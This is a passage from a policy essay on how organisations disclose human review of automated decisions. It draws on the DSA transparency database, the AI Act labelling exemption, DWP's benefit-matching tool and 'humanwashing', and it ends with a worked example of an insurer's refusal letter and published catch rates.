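The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires more standardized disclosure from online platforms. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons that covers any use of automation in the decision. Platforms other than the smallest also send these statements to a public database run by the European Commission. One field records whether software detected the content, and another whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

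The platform fills in these fields itself. The category "partially automated" can cover very different kinds of review. In one case, software finds a post and a moderator spends five minutes looking at its context. In another, software recommends removal and the moderator clicks "approve" after a second. Researchers who compare the database entries can't tell these cases apart, even if the platform answered honestly.

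There are also reasons to doubt some of the platforms' answers. In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), Drolsbach and Pröllochs analysed 156 million statements from the database's first two months. Most of the decisions were automated, but X reported using only non-automated methods. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared 353 million statements from the first 100 days with the platforms' transparency reports. They found that a considerable part of the data was inconsistent and that X had the most inconsistencies.

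In *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025), Shahi, Tessa and colleagues examined 1.58 billion moderation actions from eight months around the European elections of June 2024 and found that the earlier problems with transparency persisted.

The Commission and national regulators can investigate false answers, and the largest platforms must pay for independent audits every year. Platforms also publish the error rate of their automated moderation and the number of decisions they reversed after complaints. The DSA provides more figures than the UK form, but neither of these measures the share of errors that moderators catch, because the error rate covers only the software and the number of reversals depends on who complains.

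### When review removes the label

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The publisher is exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

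Human review therefore changes what readers learn. An unlabelled article about a council meeting might be a reporter's work, a language model's draft that an editor checked against the minutes, or a model's draft that an editor approved without reading. If a local news site publishes 200 AI-written articles a day and has one editor with seven hours to review them, she has about two minutes for each, which may be enough to correct the headline but not to check the facts.

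The Act sets no minimum standard for the review. In December 2025, a first draft of the EU's code of practice on labelling proposed that publishers using the exemption keep a record of who held editorial responsibility and when they approved the text. Such a record would help a regulator identify the person responsible, but it wouldn't show whether that person had noticed a false quotation.

The exemption has a reasonable purpose, because a label can also mislead readers. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested this in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made, because they assume full AI automation*. Participants took the label to mean that AI had done all the work. An editor who carefully checked and rewrote a draft would have grounds to object to such a label. But a more specific label, such as "Written with AI and checked against the council's minutes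 by an editor", could solve this problem without hiding the use of AI.

### From the organisation to the person affected

The policyholder with the ruined kitchen needs to know whether software influenced the refusal, who checked it and how to get another decision.

If the insurer decides solely by automated means, the GDPR requires it to tell her so and to give her meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. These duties may not apply if a handler has real involvement in the decision. The insurer must still explain in general how it uses her personal data, but the refusal letter might not mention the software's recommendation.

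The claimants whom DWP's model flags could have a similar problem. An MP asked in July 2025 whether DWP tells benefit claimants when it uses algorithms to assess their claims. The responsible minister's answer, *Social Security Benefits* (Western, 2025), referred to DWP's Personal Information Charter, which describes the department's use of AI in general. A general description doesn't tell a claimant that a model flagged her request. The employee who declined it couldn't tell her either, because DWP hides the model's role from the employee to guard against bias. DWP could keep doing this and still inform the claimant by having another office add a note after the decision.

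California's new privacy rules will require businesses to give notice before they use automated technology for a significant decision. The notice must explain what kind of output the technology produces and how the business uses it. Australia's new disclosure rule applies to privacy policies. For example, a privacy policy might tell a homeowner that her insurer uses such software, but not that the software was wrong about her kitchen.

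In the United States, the federal certification rules for health-record software require developers to give clinicians "source attributes" for predictive tools, such as a tool's intended users, the data used to develop it and whether its role is to inform, augment or replace clinical judgement. The rules are meant to give clinicians the information they need to use an output well, as the AI Act does for deployers.

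Developers of AI agents have few comparable duties. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gathered what developers had published about 30 agents, including when the agents need a user's approval and how users can monitor and stop them. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no documented way to stop four of them while they were running on their own.

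| Standard | Who informs whom | Information about human review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisation to the person affected | Whether a decision is solely automated and, if so, its logic and consequences | In force |
| California privacy rules | Business to consumer, before use | How the business uses the output, and how to opt out or appeal to a person | Businesses already using the technology must comply by January 2027 |
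| Australian privacy-policy duty | Organisation to the public | Which kinds of decisions programs make alone, and which they substantially help to make | Starts 10 December 2026 |
| US rules on source attributes | Developer to clinicians | The tool's intended role in the clinician's decision | Applied from January 2025; the government proposed removing them that December |
| AI Agent Index | Researchers to the public, from developers' documents | Approval, monitoring and ways to stop the agent | Voluntary; latest edition published February 2026 |

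Organisations may also comply without telling people anything useful. Since February 2025, Australian government agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI, a separate duty from the one on privacy policies. Researchers found that many were hard to locate or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). An insurer could likewise meet the new duty with a vague sentence near the end of a long privacy policy.

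### What would show that review works

None of the disclosure rules described here requires an organisation to publish its reviewers' catch rate, their false override rate or the time they spend on each case.

A reader can sometimes work out the time available for each review from other figures. If an insurer discloses that 10 handlers review 5,000 claims a day, each handler has about 50 seconds per claim. The UK form's field for the scale of usage is useful for this reason, provided that the department fills it in and also discloses the number of reviewers.

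The UK guidance gives an invented example of a council that allocates around 3,000 school places a year and counts how many allocations its officers override and how many appeals succeed. These are close to the right measures, but a parent couldn't tell from the number of overrides alone whether the officers had corrected mistakes or made new ones.

Another record shows how an accuracy figure can depend on the quality of the review. DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, published in February 2025, covers software that matches the health condition on a benefit claim to an official list. An older version matched conditions by spelling and turned "chronic fatigue" into "chronic renal failure". It got only 35% of conditions right, and a language model raised this to 87% in a test on 360 conditions. The software registers the claim with the closest match, and an agent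 then reviews it.

DWP lists the risk that this human review "is not meaningful". To address it, DWP trains agents to check the match and puts a reminder among the tasks on their screens. It doesn't report how many wrong matches agents correct. DWP had planned to check a sample of live matches, but this was "still outstanding" because the staff concerned seemed content with the accuracy. In the same record, DWP gives the accuracy as a monthly average of 91.4% and describes it as "constantly analysed and reviewed".

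The record doesn't show where the 91.4% comes from. If DWP counts a match as wrong only when an agent changes it, then agents are changing 8.6% of matches. If the real error rate were still 13%, as in the test, and agents never changed a correct match, they would be catching about two-thirds of the errors, and the other third would count as correct matches. Under this method, less careful agents would make the software look more accurate, and it would score 100% if they approved every match.

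DWP may calculate the figure in a better way, but readers can't tell whether the rise from 87% to 91.4% means the software improved, agents missed some errors, or the small test happened to contain difficult cases.

### Humanwashing

Organisations can also use a description of human review to make a system look safer than it is. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly its products are. They object in particular to the phrase "human in the loop", which they think implies safety but leaves out what the person sees, when she can step in and whether she makes any difference.

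They also think that the image of a loop is wrong for most decisions. In a robot's control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions to the motors. A person in that loop can see the effect of an instruction and correct it. A handler who refuses a claim doesn't normally see the result. People also use "in the loop" to mean that someone is kept informed, whether or not she controls anything.

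The criticism of the word "loop" seems less important than the criticism of unsupported claims. An insurer could drop the word, write "our experts check every refusal" and mislead its customers just as much. Wilson and colleagues suggest a useful test: find out what effect the person is supposed to have on decisions and whether there is evidence of it. Without such evidence, they regard the claim as probable humanwashing. Their paper is an argument about language and doesn't measure how common such claims are.

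A disclosure about human review can mislead even if every word is true. An insurer whose staff approve refusals without opening the files can truthfully write that a person approved each one, but a customer will probably assume that someone read her documents.

Providers and users can also mislead by describing their best-reviewed cases as typical. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* discusses recruitment in which a manager weighs up the profile of a successful candidate but rejects low-scoring candidates with a click. An employer who advertises that "a manager makes every hiring decision" would be describing only how it treats successful candidates, when the rejected candidates, who are the most likely to want a review, did not get one.

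Claims about whole groups of systems are especially hard to support. In a press release about a batch of records describing algorithmic tools, the UK government claimed that wherever civil servants use such tools to decide faster, the records show how trained staff still make the final decision. Departments wrote these records themselves, so the records are evidence of what the departments intend, but they can't show whether staff would stop a wrong output.

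It would be unfair to call DWP's record on advances humanwashing because one sentence is too broad. DWP hides the score from reviewers and includes a control group, which is more than most organisations claim to do. But an opinion piece in Computer Weekly argues that public bodies avoid some of the limits on automated decisions by pointing to human input, and gives the medical matching tool as an example. An organisation with an incentive to do this should have to support its description of human review with figures.

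### The case against fuller disclosure

The most practical objection is cost. Completing the UK form takes a few hours, but measuring a catch rate takes longer. The test with 96 seeded errors described earlier would cost about £160 in handlers' time, and experts would also have to choose the errors and check the results. An insurer that handles thousands of claims can easily afford this, but a charity that uses AI to sort 50 grant applications a year can't, and it couldn't plant 96 errors in so few applications. Rules could allow small organisations to report that they haven't measured the catch rate.

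Fraud departments worry about gaming, in which people change their behaviour to avoid detection. Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* reports that DWP at first withheld an assessment of whether its advances model treated groups fairly, because it was concerned that publication would help fraudsters understand the model. In July 2025 DWP published an assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, in which it found minimal concerns but announced that it would retrain the model. The operational details that DWP released after years of campaigning still had heavy redactions about the data, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*.

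The risk of gaming depends on what an organisation discloses. If the insurer revealed that it reviews only claims above £5,000, a fraudster would claim £4,900. Knowing the average review time would help him much less. He could roughly judge his chances from the share of wrong payments that reviewers catch, so the insurer might give that figure to its regulator and publish only the share of wrong refusals they catch. The UK government's guidance similarly advises caution about disclosing technical details and data, but suggests that it may still be safe to describe how a tool fits into a decision.

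Suppliers object that disclosure could reveal trade secrets, which is a plausible reason to withhold a model's design but a poor one to withhold the results of human review. The catch rate comes from the deployer's staff, and a competitor couldn't use it to copy the software. The UK government warns departments that using the commercial exemption too broadly would defeat the purpose of the records. It also expects companies that sell to public bodies to accept this level of openness.

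A trade secret claim doesn't automatically exempt a company from disclosure under EU law either. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a refused phone contract, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain how it used a person's data in an automated decision. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the person's.

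A more difficult problem is that organisations required to publish these figures could manipulate them. An insurer could plant obvious errors, such as a refusal for a policyholder who hasn't made a claim, and report that its handlers caught 95% of them. Another insurer that planted realistic errors might report 40% and look worse, even if its handlers were better. A published catch rate therefore needs to include a description of the planted errors, and ideally someone outside the organisation should choose them.

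### A disclosure for the burst pipe

The insurer could put a short explanation in the refusal letter and the test results on its website. Suppose the claims service labels 2,000 claims "refuse" in three months. Experts recheck a random sample of these labels and estimate that 100 of the 2,000 are wrong. Handlers review all of them, catching 40% of the wrong labels and wrongly changing 1% of the correct ones. The letter might read:

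> Software from another company recommended that we refuse your claim because it classed the damage as a slow leak. A claims handler with the authority to pay your claim reviewed this recommendation before we made our decision. The handler saw the recommendation first, then opened your claim form, photographs and the plumber's invoice. We estimate that about 3 in 100 refusals we send are wrong. If you think yours is wrong, you can ask for a second handler, who will decide your claim without seeing the software's answer or the first decision. You can also send us new evidence.

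The estimate follows from the figures above. The handlers correct 40 of the 100 wrong refusals and leave 60. They also turn 19 of the 1,900 correct refusals into payments, so the insurer sends 1,941 refusal letters. About 3.1% of those are wrong. This is more useful to the policyholder than the catch rate, because it tells her something about the letter in her hand. The website has room for the rest:

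> Our software assesses every household claim. If it recommends payment, we pay without a person checking first, but a handler reviews any claim it recommends refusing. From January to March, our handlers reviewed 2,000 recommended refusals and spent a median of four minutes on each. We tested the handlers with 96 wrong refusals, based on our past mistakes and chosen by an outside auditor. They corrected 38, or 40%. Allowing for chance, the true figure is probably between 30% and 50%. The handlers also wrongly changed about 1% of correct refusals.

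Few insurers would publish this by choice, since it would show that their handlers miss more than half of the wrong refusals. A competitor with a worse review step could look better by writing that "experienced professionals check every decision". A disclosure rule for all insurers would remove that advantage.

An insurer without test results could still use most of the letter. It could replace the estimate with a statement that it hasn't measured how often its refusals are wrong. It shouldn't claim that the handler opened the plumber's invoice unless its software records which documents she opened. If the record shows that she didn't open the invoice, the insurer should have someone read it before sending the letter.
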